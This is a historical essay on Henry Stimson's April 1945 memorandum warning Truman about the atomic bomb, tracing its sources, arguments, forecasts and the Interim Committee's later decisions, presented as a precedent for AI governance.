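# Stimson's April 1945 Memorandum to Truman on the Atomic Bomb and Its Use as a Precedent for AI Governance

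## How the warning reached Truman on 25 April 1945

On 25 April 1945 Henry L. Stimson, the US Secretary of War, took President Harry S. Truman a three-page memorandum on the atomic bomb, which nobody had yet tested. Stimson warned that the weapon might lead to the complete destruction of modern civilisation, and that controlling it would require inspection of a kind no government had contemplated. Writers on AI governance now cite the memorandum as a precedent because a senior official saw the danger in a new technology before anyone had shown that it worked.

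Stimson was 77, a Republican lawyer who had served as Secretary of War under President Taft and Secretary of State under President Hoover. He had been involved with the bomb project for more than three years. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942), Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime science, listed the five men who handled policy for it: Vice President Henry Wallace, Stimson, the army chief of staff George Marshall, the chemist and Harvard president James Conant, and himself. When the army took over construction later that year, Stimson picked General Leslie Groves to run the work.

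That work was the Manhattan Project, the secret programme, led by the US with British participation, that built the first atomic bombs. Stimson called the bomb S-1 in his diary. Groves (1945) reported in *Atomic Fission Bombs*, the paper he prepared for Truman's briefing, that the project had spent $1,493 million by the end of March 1945. About 79,000 people were building or operating the uranium plants in Tennessee. A site at Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium, and about 6,100 people worked at the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

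On 25 April, the war in Europe was twelve days from ending. Japan was near defeat, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*: a single fire-bomb raid on Tokyo in March had killed nearly 100,000 people, and the US Navy had cut the home islands' supply lines. American planners still expected the Japanese to fight to the end, so they expected an invasion with heavy casualties.

### The warnings of 1944

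Stimson's main ideas had been circulating in secret for about a year. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and learned of the project when he reached England. On 22 May 1944 he wrote to the British prime minister, Winston Churchill. *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944) is largely a report on the scientific work, but it also warns of what the weapon could do to relations between states. In July he set out the political argument at length in a paper for President Franklin Roosevelt, and he published long passages of it after the war.

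Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) sets out the argument he had made to Roosevelt. Without an agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. Other countries would be able to follow, because the project had turned out smaller than anyone expected and the work kept revealing easier ways to make the explosive material. Preventing a race prepared in secret would require openness about industry and even about military preparations, which no state would concede unless every state gained a guarantee of common security in return. Bohr therefore wanted the United States and Britain to approach their allies early, while the war still held the alliance together and before the bomb was finished. In a second memorandum, dated 24 March 1945, he added that an offer made after competing programmes were already advanced would look like coercion.

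Bohr persuaded neither leader. Churchill angrily rejected his suggestion, according to the CERN Courier. Roosevelt spoke with Bohr at length in August 1944, but on 18 September he and Churchill signed an aide-mémoire at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York state, rejecting the proposal to inform the world with a view to an international agreement. Atomic Archive's copy, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), is dated 19 September and also calls for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Roosevelt showed the paper to none of his advisers, according to a history of the project by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. Stimson later had to ask the British for a copy, and the covering note survives as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

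Bush learned of this on 22 September, when Roosevelt called him to the White House and talked freely about sharing the bomb with Britain after the war. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) describes a president worried mainly about security, who wondered how far he could trust Bohr and how the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter, who arranged Bohr's visit, had come to know anything about the bomb. Bush's summary of Bohr's ideas is badly garbled. He thought Bohr wanted to threaten Germany with the bomb and have the British and Americans keep the peace by controlling it jointly. Bohr had argued for nearly the opposite in his paper to Roosevelt, and his proposal had little chance when it reached officials in this form.

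Bush nonetheless shared Bohr's fear of a secret race. Three days later he raised it with Stimson, and he recorded the conversation in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). He told Stimson that an Anglo-American attempt to hold the bomb closely might drive the Soviet Union to build its own in secret and lead to a clash "say 20 years from now". He thought that full scientific exchange among all countries would reduce that danger, and that an international agreement deserved careful study. Stimson agreed that it should be studied but was "very pessimistic" about getting Roosevelt to concentrate on the subject. He thought they should still try, if only to complete the record. He had neither the strength nor the time to work the question out himself. Bush offered to draft a short statement with Conant, and Stimson "grasped at this".

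The result was the memorandum of 30 September 1944, in which Bush and Conant argued that rivals could catch up within about four years and that secrecy would fail. They also foresaw hydrogen bombs far more powerful than the weapons Los Alamos was then designing. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, lists the danger of a global arms race and the need for international inspection among their other themes. Their main remedy was the free interchange of scientific information, which they called "a great step forward in removing some of the dangers to civilization" (quoted in Turchetti 2020, *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*).

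Wellerstein (2012) notes in *Biological Warfare* that Stimson was not yet convinced. In October Bush tried another route, proposing international exchange among biologists as a guard against secret germ weapons. He did so partly on the proposal's merits and partly as an "entering wedge" for the bomb, which he could not discuss openly. Wellerstein finds the scheme too hopeful, since a state can send scientists to conferences and still run a hidden programme. That weakness also matters for Stimson's memorandum because it calls for rights of inspection, which are much harder to concede than attendance at a conference.

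Bush and Conant's papers are the clearest source for what Stimson told Truman. They wrote to Stimson directly, at his request, seven months before the briefing. Parts of Bohr's texts resemble the memorandum, especially the forecast of cheaper production methods, but Bohr addressed them to others.

### What Truman already knew

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945 and Truman took office the same day. As a senator, Truman had led investigations into war spending and had come across the atomic bomb project without learning what it was. In 1943 Stimson telephoned to warn him off one of its plants. Congressman Albert Engel had not been told what the project was either. *Documents from Restricted Data* includes a letter of February 1945 in which he threatened to attack its budget in public unless the army told him what the money was for. Roosevelt had allowed the army to brief seven members of Congress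 in general terms, but Truman is not listed among them.

On the evening of 12 April, Stimson spoke briefly to the new president about the weapon. Truman later recalled that James Byrnes also told him about it, saying that the United States was perfecting an explosive great enough to destroy the whole world. Byrnes had been Roosevelt's director of war mobilisation and would soon be Truman's Secretary of State. Because the wording comes from Truman's later memory, it should carry less weight than records written in April 1945.

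Nearly two weeks passed before Stimson (1945), in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, asked on 24 April for a talk "as soon as possible on a highly secret matter". He explained that he had mentioned it soon after Truman took office but had not pressed it because of the strain the president was under. The letter says the matter is urgent because it bears on "our present foreign relations", and it mentions neither the bomb nor the war against Japan. Groves's report is dated 23 April, so the War Department was preparing the briefing before Stimson formally asked for it.

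### The meeting

Stimson and Groves both recorded the meeting that day, Stimson in his diary and Groves in a short note. Burr reprints both records in his collection and describes Groves going in by the "back door" to escape the reporters watching the White House. Groves attended only part of the discussion. Truman had two papers to read, Stimson's three pages and Groves's 23, and the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes.

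Groves wrote with relief that Truman "did not show any concern over the amount of funds being spent". More than a decade later, Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting the reading of the long report and complained, "I don't like to read papers". By his account, Stimson replied that they could not put it any more concisely because the project was a big one. Alex Wellerstein repeats the exchange in the document notes to his book *The Most Awful Responsibility*, but warns that an interview Groves gave in about 1963 is self-justifying and needs heavy scepticism. The exchange may well have happened, but it is one participant's story, told long after Truman had become famous for plain speaking.

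According to the history published by Atomic Archive, Truman asked numerous questions and made clear that he understood what the bomb meant for diplomacy and for the war. Wellerstein doubts that anyone could digest so much new and surprising material in 45 minutes. As later evidence of confusion, he cites Truman's journal entry of 25 July, in which Truman wrote that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein argues, against most scholars, that Truman sincerely but wrongly believed this. The two views are partly compatible, because Truman could have understood at the meeting that he would soon have a weapon of great diplomatic importance and still not have understood what the plans meant for a city.

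The meeting took place 82 days before the first nuclear test on 16 July and 103 days before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, so Stimson based his warning of the end of civilisation on the forecasts of physicists and engineers.

### Two papers with different purposes

Those forecasts fill much of Groves's report. Groves predicted that each bomb would be as powerful as 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, and later ones perhaps as much as 100,000. He described two designs. The gun type fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, so that together they exceed the critical mass, the minimum needed for an explosion. The implosion type squeezes a sphere of plutonium with conventional explosives until it becomes dense enough to explode.

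| | Gun type | Implosion type |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yield (tons of TNT) | 8,000 to 20,000 | 4,000 to 6,000 |
| Test planned | none thought necessary | early July 1945 |
| First weapon ready | about 1 August 1945 | latter part of August 1945 |
| Rate after that | a second by the end of the year, then one about every sixty days | one every ten days |

The timetable for the gun-type bomb, the kind that destroyed Hiroshima, proved largely accurate. The estimate of the implosion bomb's yield was far too low. After the July test, Groves put the energy released at the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT or more.

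The report names the target without qualification: "The target is and was always expected to be Japan." The previous autumn, however, Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in the Hyde Park aide-mémoire only that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration," be used against the Japanese. Four days after signing it, Roosevelt asked Bush whether the United States should use the bomb on Japan or test it at home and merely threaten to use it. Bush recorded the question in another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), dated 23 September. He and Roosevelt agreed that it could wait. By April 1945 an air group had trained for the mission, and its first units were about to leave for their base overseas. Neither of the papers that Truman read called for a decision on whether to go ahead.

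Burr reports that the historians Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that Truman made a real choice between forms of diplomacy and warfare, while Barton Bernstein thinks Truman simply took it for granted that using the bomb was both expected and right. The briefing papers fit Bernstein's view better, at least for April.

Groves reported on the programme's history, plants, security, costs and schedule, while Stimson wanted Truman to think about the world after the war. They differed most on the future. Groves described it in language almost as dark as Stimson's, warning that atomic energy, if misused, "can lead our civilization to annihilation", but his remedy was for the United States to stay ahead. For this he listed continued research, a better bomb, full cooperation with Britain, and the movement of the world's available uranium and thorium into American and British hands. An agreement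 with Belgium already covered the rich ores of the Congo, and he expected further deals with Brazil, the Netherlands and the Indian state of Travancore. He mentioned control by "the major peace-loving nations" without saying who they were, and reported that Soviet agents had been after the project's secrets since early 1943.

Stimson's *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) also starts from the American lead but denies that it can last. If so, buying up ore and improving the bomb could only gain time. Truman therefore received a plan for keeping the lead and an argument that no such plan would work for long, both within the same 45 minutes.

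### Who drafted the memorandum

The memorandum went to Truman as Stimson's, but he did not write it alone. Wellerstein attributes it to Stimson "and his staff" without naming them. The likeliest helpers are Harvey Bundy and George Harrison, the two special assistants who, according to Paperless Archives, linked Stimson with Groves and the project. Bush also went through Bundy to reach Stimson in September 1944. Their jobs make Bundy and Harrison plausible drafters but don't prove that either wrote any of it.

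The origin of the memorandum's last point is better documented than that of the rest. This point, the one practical step the memorandum offered Truman, proposes a "select committee of particular qualifications" to advise the administration and Congress on what to do once the project was no longer fully secret. Groves's report, finished two days earlier, makes the same proposal in nearly the same words, and Groves credits it to Harrison, a life-insurance executive whom Stimson had asked, with Roosevelt's approval, to prepare plans for the postwar period. Stimson set up the committee in May as the Interim Committee.

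## What the memorandum says, point by point

Stimson attached the memorandum to his diary entry for 25 April 1945, and the original is now among his papers at Yale University. He published the text in February 1947 in his *Harper's Magazine* article "The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb." Both versions have nine numbered paragraphs, with one important difference between them.

In paragraph 4 Stimson imagined a small country conquering a great one with atomic bombs. The 1947 text then omits a reference to "the estimated capabilities of other nations", which Stimson says in a footnote "in no way affects the course of the argument". In the original *Memorandum discussed with the President*, he conceded that Russia was probably the only other nation that could begin production within the next few years. The argument survives the cut, but readers of the 1947 version find a warning about small countries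 and unnamed groups, without being told, as Truman was, that the only likely rival in the near future was a wartime ally.

The other difference, a trivial one, is that *Harper's* printed "theretofore" at the end of paragraph 6, where the original has "heretofore". *American Heritage* reprinted the article in 2026 as *Why We Used the Atomic Bomb*, with both changes, so anyone who quotes from that version will also miss the reference to Russia.

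### From a temporary lead to a threatened civilisation

In paragraph 1 Stimson told Truman that within four months the United States would "in all probability" have finished "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history", and that one bomb could destroy a whole city. In paragraph 2 he wrote that Britain had shared in the development, but that the United States physically controlled the resources for building and using the bomb, and that no other nation could reach that position "for some years".

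In paragraph 3, Stimson argued that it was "practically certain" that the United States could not keep its lead indefinitely, and he gave two reasons. The first was that scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process, though few knew all of it. German scientists had discovered fission in 1938, and Groves mentioned in his companion report that the French government held some of the first patents. The second was that the bomb would become cheaper. It still took a huge industrial effort and raw materials "temporarily" in American and British hands, but Stimson thought it "extremely probable" that scientists would find easier methods and learn to use more widespread materials. Smaller nations "or even groups" could then build bombs, or at least a larger nation could build them much faster.

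Groves's report contains evidence on both sides of this forecast. He described recoverable uranium as scarce. The only deposits of even moderate size he knew of were in the Congo, northern Canada and the Colorado plateau. The United States and Britain had set up a joint trust with $25 million to acquire ore abroad. A government that believed uranium was this scarce could hope to keep its monopoly for a long time by controlling the ore.

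On the other hand, a latecomer who learned that all three of the project's methods worked would have to pay for only one kind of large plant. The project had built three because its managers expected at least one method to fail. Two of the methods separate uranium-235, the explosive kind, from the rest of the uranium. Gaseous diffusion forces a uranium gas through porous membranes, and the electromagnetic method bends the paths of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field. The third method uses a graphite pile, an early form of nuclear reactor, to turn uranium into plutonium.

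In paragraph 4 Stimson added that a "willful nation or group" might one day build the weapon in secret and use it suddenly against a much larger and richer opponent. Even a very powerful nation might fall within a few days if it suspected nothing. In paragraph 5 he concluded that because the world's "moral advancement" lagged behind its technical development, it would eventually be "at the mercy of such a weapon", and "modern civilization might be completely destroyed".

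The power of a single bomb matters little to this argument, because the loss of one city does not end a civilisation. Stimson did not mention the hydrogen bomb, although Bush and Conant had warned him of it seven months earlier. American bombers could already burn down much of a city without atomic weapons. But as Stimson pointed out in his 1947 article, the Tokyo fire raid of March 1945 took hundreds of bombers, while one B-29 carried the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. (He also wrote that the Tokyo raid caused more casualties, which later estimates make doubtful.) With atomic bombs, a small country might do what had until then required a great power's air force.

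### Unstated assumptions

Stimson assumed, without discussing why, that a bomb that was cheaper to build would also be easier to hide. This is plausible, since no small country could have concealed anything the size of the Tennessee plants, but a cheaper project isn't always easier to hide.

He also moved from what countries would be able to do to what some country would do. His remark about moral advancement supplies the missing step, because the spread of the bomb would be much less alarming if moral progress had kept pace with technology. Stimson offered no evidence that it had fallen behind, but Truman was unlikely to dispute the claim after more than five years of world war.

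Stimson also assumed that the victim could not hit back. He considered only an "unsuspecting" victim and did not ask whether it might have its own bombs in reserve. Later strategists based the theory of deterrence on the opposite case, in which a country keeps some of its bombers or submarines safe from a first strike and can destroy the attacker afterwards. An attacker who knows this has good reason not to start.

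The weakest step in Stimson's argument is from paragraph 4, where he says one country might conquer another within days, to paragraph 5, where he says civilisation might be destroyed. Conquest does not usually destroy civilisation, so his conclusion needs a further assumption, such as many countries striking and retaliating in turn. Stimson instead used "in other words" to link the world's being at the mercy of the bomb to the end of civilisation, as though the two claims were the same. His wording does become more cautious as the argument proceeds, from "practically certain" for the end of the monopoly to "might" for conquest and destruction.

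### Control, sharing and responsibility

On the day of the briefing, delegates from the Allied countries met in San Francisco to begin drafting the United Nations Charter. Hardly any of them knew the bomb existed. In paragraph 6, Stimson wrote that it would be "unrealistic" to approach any world peace organisation unless America's leaders appreciated the power of the new weapon.

Stimson added that no system of control yet considered would be adequate. He knew earlier systems because, as Secretary of State, he had led the American delegation to the London Naval Conference of 1930, which limited the size of the main navies. Governments could count one another's battleships from a distance, but they could not count bombs that way or tell what a closed factory made. He therefore expected control to require "thoroughgoing rights of inspection and internal controls" beyond anything the United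 States had contemplated.

Inspection rights would let outsiders into a country's plants, while internal controls would let a government restrict its own scientists and companies. Stimson wrote that control would be very difficult "inside any particular country" as well as between countries. His wording would include the United States, though he did not tell Truman outright that Americans might have to admit foreign inspectors.

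In paragraph 7 Stimson called whether to share the bomb, and on what terms, "a primary question of our foreign relations", but he did not answer it. He had raised it with Roosevelt on 15 March, according to a diary entry he later quoted. He described two schools of thought. One wanted the countries that already controlled the project to keep it secret, and the other wanted international control "based upon freedom both of science and of access". He told Roosevelt that they had to settle the matter before using the first bomb. Roosevelt agreed, but the question was still open when he died.

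Stimson argued in the April memorandum that the monopoly on the bomb could not last, which undermines the case for secrecy. He had told Roosevelt that a decision on control had to come before the bomb was first used, but he did not repeat this to Truman in writing. That deadline was the most demanding part of his advice to Roosevelt, and without it Truman could treat control as a problem for after the war.

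Truman was also less free to decide than paragraph 7 suggests. Groves summarised the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill had signed in August 1943. Under it, neither the United States nor Britain could pass information about the bomb to another country, or use the bomb against anyone, without the other's consent.

Stimson gave a moral reason for facing the question of sharing. He wrote that American leadership in the war and in developing the bomb had placed "a certain moral responsibility upon us", and that if the country shirked it, it would bear serious responsibility for any disaster to civilisation that followed. He did not discuss what the United States owed to the people its first bombs would kill.

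In paragraph 8, Stimson writes hopefully that if "the problem of the proper use of this weapon" could be solved, the United States would have a chance to bring about a world order in which peace and civilisation "can be saved". "Proper use" is ambiguous. Stimson may have meant international control, with the bomb as the reason for countries to accept it. But he could also have meant using the American lead to press other countries into a settlement, and nothing else in the memorandum rules that out.

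Under paragraph 9, the proposed committee would advise the government and Congress and, until secrecy ended, would also help the War Department prepare for postwar problems. Neither task covered whether or how to use the bomb.

### What Stimson left out

Stimson did not mention Japan in any of the nine paragraphs. Truman knew the target from Groves's report, but Stimson's memorandum contained no argument against the bombing. Stimson wrote in 1947 that he had never heard the president or any other responsible member of the government suggest that the United States should not use atomic energy in the war. But Roosevelt had asked Bush in September 1944 about threatening Japan with the bomb without using it, so Stimson's statement can be true only of what he himself heard.

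In the same passage, Stimson recalled that officials had thought the bomb "as legitimate as any other of the deadly explosive weapons". But Wellerstein, in the document notes to *The Most Awful Responsibility*, concludes from the April memorandum that Stimson plainly did not see it as just another weapon. Stimson seems to have accepted the bomb as a legitimate weapon for the war while fearing its effect on the peace that followed.

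Stimson did not propose stopping or slowing the work. American leaders had begun the project partly because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany was now close to surrender, an obvious occasion to ask whether the project should go on, but he did not raise the question.

Stimson did not design a treaty. He named no inspecting body, no penalty for a country caught building bombs and no first step towards the Soviet Union. He proposed a direct approach to Moscow only on 11 September 1945, in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*. Burr describes the April memorandum as a discussion paper, which helps explain its lack of detail. Stimson was introducing a new president to the problem and wanted a committee to work on the answer.

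### Civilisation and human survival

Paragraph 5 describes a civilizational risk, meaning that organized modern society might be destroyed whether or not humanity survives. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Stimson did not mention extinction or consider whether survivors could rebuild, and a collapse of civilization would be an existential catastrophe only if they never recovered. It is also unclear how much of the world he had in mind, since he wrote of "modern civilization" in paragraph 5 and "our civilization" in paragraph 8.

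Stimson used broader language near the end of his 1947 article, where he wrote that "man's ability to destroy himself is very nearly complete". This comes much closer to a warning about extinction, but he wrote it after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so it is poor evidence of what he believed in April 1945. Scientists also did not describe nuclear winter, the best-known way a nuclear war could threaten people everywhere, until the early 1980s. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests.

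Stimson gave no date or probability for the catastrophe, only "eventually" and "might". Wellerstein takes the warning to be about a weapon left unchecked after the war, which fits the hope in paragraph 8. On that reading, Stimson was forecasting what could happen if nobody established control, so the survival of civilisation since 1945 neither refutes nor supports his forecast.

### How the forecasts turned out

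His narrower forecasts are easier to check.

| Forecast | Stimson's wording | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The bomb will be ready within four months | "in all probability" | Correct: first test on 16 July 1945 |
| The American monopoly will end | "practically certain" | Correct: Soviet test on 29 August 1949 |
| Production will become easier and cheaper | "extremely probable" | Correct, especially for enriching uranium |
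| Smaller nations will be able to build bombs | "extremely probable" | Correct, though few have done so |
| Groups will be able to build bombs | included with smaller nations | No known case |
| A small nation could conquer a great one by surprise | "might" | No case |

The Soviet test came four years and four months after the briefing. "Some years" was too vague to be far wrong, but the clause Stimson cut in 1947 was specific and correct. Even in September 1945, after the bomb had worked, his expert advisers estimated that the Soviet Union would need anywhere from four to twenty years.

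In paragraph 3, Stimson expected rivals to catch up through common scientific knowledge and better methods. The Soviets took a somewhat different route. Their first bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed to Moscow. Stimson did not mention espionage, though Groves did.

Since then the bomb has spread slowly. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. North Korea and Israel are small countries, so Stimson was right that the weapon would not remain with the great powers.

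Stimson did not describe the largest danger, however, which came from the openly acknowledged arsenals of the United States and Russia. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, with about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. These two countries own most of the warheads and could do far more damage to civilisation with them than a small state could with a few bombs built in secret.

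Production did become easier. Gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so that the heavier atoms move outwards, use about a fiftieth of the electricity that gas diffusion does and fit into buildings much easier to hide. Pakistan used them to make material for its first bombs, and a network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Prospectors also found far more uranium than Groves expected.

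But a bomb still requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes an industrial plant. This is probably the main reason no group is known to have built a bomb. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had ample money and an interest in nuclear weapons but never came close to making one.

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons may explain some of the gap between what Stimson feared and what happened. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States also promised to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes.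 If these measures kept the number of nuclear states small, that number is weak evidence against Stimson's forecast, because he was arguing for this general kind of control.

It is hard to tell how much non-proliferation efforts achieved. Some governments joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they had already decided that they did not want the bomb, and Sweden gave up its own programme before the treaty took effect. Non-state groups face both physical and policy barriers, since plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make and governments guard what they have. No small country has tried to conquer a large one by surprise, but that is probably due more to the main nuclear powers' ability to retaliate than to non-proliferation.

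Iraq came closest to testing Stimson's fear of secret production under inspection. It had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, but in the 1980s it secretly tried to enrich uranium, partly by the electromagnetic method the Manhattan Project had used. Inspectors had concentrated on the sites Iraq declared, and they discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites. This agreement comes nearer to the inspection Stimson described in paragraph 6, but countries can decline to sign it.

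## From the Interim Committee to the failure of international control

Truman approved the select committee that Stimson had proposed in paragraph 9, and it first met on 9 May 1945, two weeks after the briefing. Stimson called it the Interim Committee because he expected a permanent body to take over after the war. He chaired it, with George Harrison as his deputy. James Byrnes, the future Secretary of State, was Truman's personal representative. The other members were Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy; William Clayton, an Assistant Secretary of State; Vannevar Bush; James Conant; and the physicist Karl Compton. Four Manhattan Project physicists advised the committee as a scientific panel: J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl Compton's brother Arthur.

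The committee's official job was to study "temporary war controls and later publicity" and to recommend postwar policy on research, control and legislation, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). The committee also took up the use of the bomb, which this remit did not mention, although Arthur Compton recalled that use already seemed "a foregone conclusion". Groves later said the committee existed less to give advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. Groves disliked civilian interference and may have enjoyed belittling the committee, but its record on the use of the bomb fits his description fairly well.

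### The meeting of 31 May

The scientific panel joined the committee on 31 May, and Marshall and Groves also attended. Stimson opened with the theme of his April memorandum. *Four Days in May* (Malloy 2009) quotes him as saying that the project meant "a new relationship of man to the universe". If possible, they had to make the bomb "an assurance of future peace rather than a menace to civilization". Otherwise it might become "a Frankenstein which would eat us up". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History places these remarks at the first meeting, on 9 May, but its account has Oppenheimer and Lawrence speaking in the same discussion, so 31 May must be right.

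The participants spent most of the morning on postwar questions, above all what to tell the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer favoured a free exchange of information on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Marshall, the army's chief of staff, was surprisingly open to cooperation and suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the first test. Byrnes objected that if the Americans told the Soviets anything, even in general terms, Stalin would ask to join the partnership. He wanted to push ahead with research and production while trying to improve relations with Moscow, and the others went along with him. According to OSTI's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the meeting favoured maintaining American superiority and secrecy for the time being. Stimson had wanted a committee to plan for the end of the American monopoly, but three weeks into its work the committee recommended something close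 to Groves's programme for prolonging it.

Over lunch, some of those present discussed demonstrating the bomb without killing anyone. Lawrence recalled Oppenheimer and Groves replying that the only way to demonstrate it was on "a real target of built-up structures". In the afternoon the committee discussed using the bomb on Japan. Stimson concluded that they could not warn the Japanese or concentrate on a civilian area, but that they should make "a profound psychological impression" on as many people as possible. Conant suggested that the ideal target would be a "vital war plant" with many workers and "closely surrounded by workers' houses", and Stimson agreed.

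Only two weeks earlier Stimson had told Truman that the rule of sparing civilians should apply, as far as possible, to new weapons as well. On 29 May Marshall suggested to Stimson that they first use the bomb on a purely military target, such as a large naval base, and attack manufacturing areas only after telling people to leave. Neither man knew that the Target Committee, a group of scientists and air force officers under Groves, had agreed the day before to aim at the centre of a city and disregard the factories, which were small and scattered around the edges. On 30 May Stimson demanded to see the committee's report, told Groves that he was "the kingpin" on this matter, and rejected its three targets, Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata.

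It is uncertain why Stimson gave way a day later, since the minutes of the afternoon are thin and Marshall, his likeliest ally, had left at lunch. Malloy offers several conjectures. Los Alamos had designed the bomb to flatten a city's light buildings, and the fire raids on Japan had made attacks on cities seem normal. Stimson also seems to have persuaded himself that a war plant among houses was a military target. Groves let him believe this and did not tell the meeting that the Target Committee meant to ignore the plants. According to Burr's summary, Bernstein calls the choice an uneasy endorsement of "terror bombing", because the workers' houses would contain women and children.

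In Malloy's account of that afternoon, nobody asked how destroying a city would affect the chances of controlling the bomb later, although the committee had spent the morning discussing control.

### No warning to Japan, and one dissent

The next day, 1 June, the committee met executives of DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, which had helped to build or run the plants. Byrnes then proposed, and the committee agreed, that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and without warning. Byrnes reportedly went straight from the meeting to tell Truman, who agreed.

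In June, a group of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make international control much harder to achieve, and that an arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to the world on a desert or barren island instead. No other advice sent to Stimson before Hiroshima applied the reasoning of his April memorandum so directly to the decision he faced.

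On 16 June the committee's Science Panel (1945) took the opposite side. It could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It leaned towards the view of some scientists who thought using the bomb would improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. But it also advised telling the Soviet Union, France and China, before the bomb was used, that it might be ready during the war, and asking how they could cooperate.

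The committee adopted part of this advice. On 21 June it confirmed its recommendation on using the bomb and proposed that Truman tell Stalin about the project at the Potsdam conference. At the same meeting, Burr notes, it recommended revoking the clause of the Quebec Agreement that required British consent to any use of the bomb. When Truman approached Stalin on 24 July, he mentioned only a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say that it was atomic or invite cooperation.

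Bard had joined in the unanimous recommendation of 1 June, but he changed his mind. In his *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* of 27 June, Bard (1945) told Stimson that Japan should have a preliminary warning, say two or three days before the attack. His main stated reason was America's position as "a great humanitarian nation" and its people's sense of fair play. He also suspected that the Japanese government was looking for an opportunity to surrender. He suggested that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the China coast after Potsdam, where they could explain Russia's position, give some information about the bomb and pass on whatever assurances Truman cared to make about the emperor. He thought nobody's estimate of the plan's chances was worth much, and that "the only way to find out is to try it out".

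Bard did not oppose using the bomb if Japan refused, and he did not mention postwar control. His dissent was closer to Stimson's thinking about Japan than to the April memorandum. On 2 July Stimson proposed to Truman a warning that would give the Japanese time to surrender. He thought the warning was more likely to succeed if it let them keep their dynasty. The proposal did not mention the bomb. The ultimatum that Truman and his allies issued from Potsdam on 26 July omitted the passage on the dynasty and did not mention an atomic weapon.

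### The bomb as a card to play against Moscow

In his diary for 14 May, less than three weeks after he warned Truman about the end of civilisation, Stimson recorded telling his assistant secretary, John McCloy, that the United States "held all the cards" in dealing with the Soviet Union. In the entry, which Burr quotes, he called the hand "a royal straight flush" because the Soviets needed American help and industry, and the Americans would soon have a unique weapon. The next day he worried that Truman might have to meet Stalin before the bomb, the "master card", was ready.

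The diary and the memorandum can be reconciled except on timing. If the monopoly was going to end, the United States had only a few years to trade it for something, and a Soviet promise to accept inspection would have been worth a great deal. As a bargainer, Stimson had reason to wait until the United States had demonstrated the bomb's power, but in March he had told Roosevelt that they had to settle the question of control before the bomb's first use.

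Stimson changed his mind several times about what to ask of the Soviets in exchange for sharing the secret of the bomb. On 31 December 1944 he told Roosevelt that the secret could not be kept for ever, but that they should not take the Soviets into their confidence until they were sure of "a real quid pro quo". The possible terms he discussed with Truman on 6 June 1945 had become very demanding: settlements over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. The two men agreed to tell Moscow nothing until the bomb had proved successful.

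At the same meeting Stimson reported the committee's only suggestion for control, which was that each country would promise to make its atomic work public and an international body with full powers of inspection would check that it did. Stimson admitted that it was imperfect and that the Soviets might refuse, in which case he thought the American lead would serve as insurance. This was the closest he came before Hiroshima to saying who would carry out inspections.

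At Potsdam in July, Stimson tightened his conditions again. He asked Truman whether it could be safe to share the bomb with Russia "while she was still a police state", and wanted the Soviet government to guarantee personal liberties first. No Soviet leader was likely to meet that condition, so it amounted to indefinite delay.

### The September memorandum

In the letter accompanying his paper of 11 September 1945, Stimson told Truman he no longer believed that the bomb could serve as "a direct lever" to change Russia from within. He thought a demand for reform would cause so much resentment that it would make agreement less likely. He still hoped for a freer Russia, but he expected that to take a long time and thought closer relations over the bomb might speed it up.

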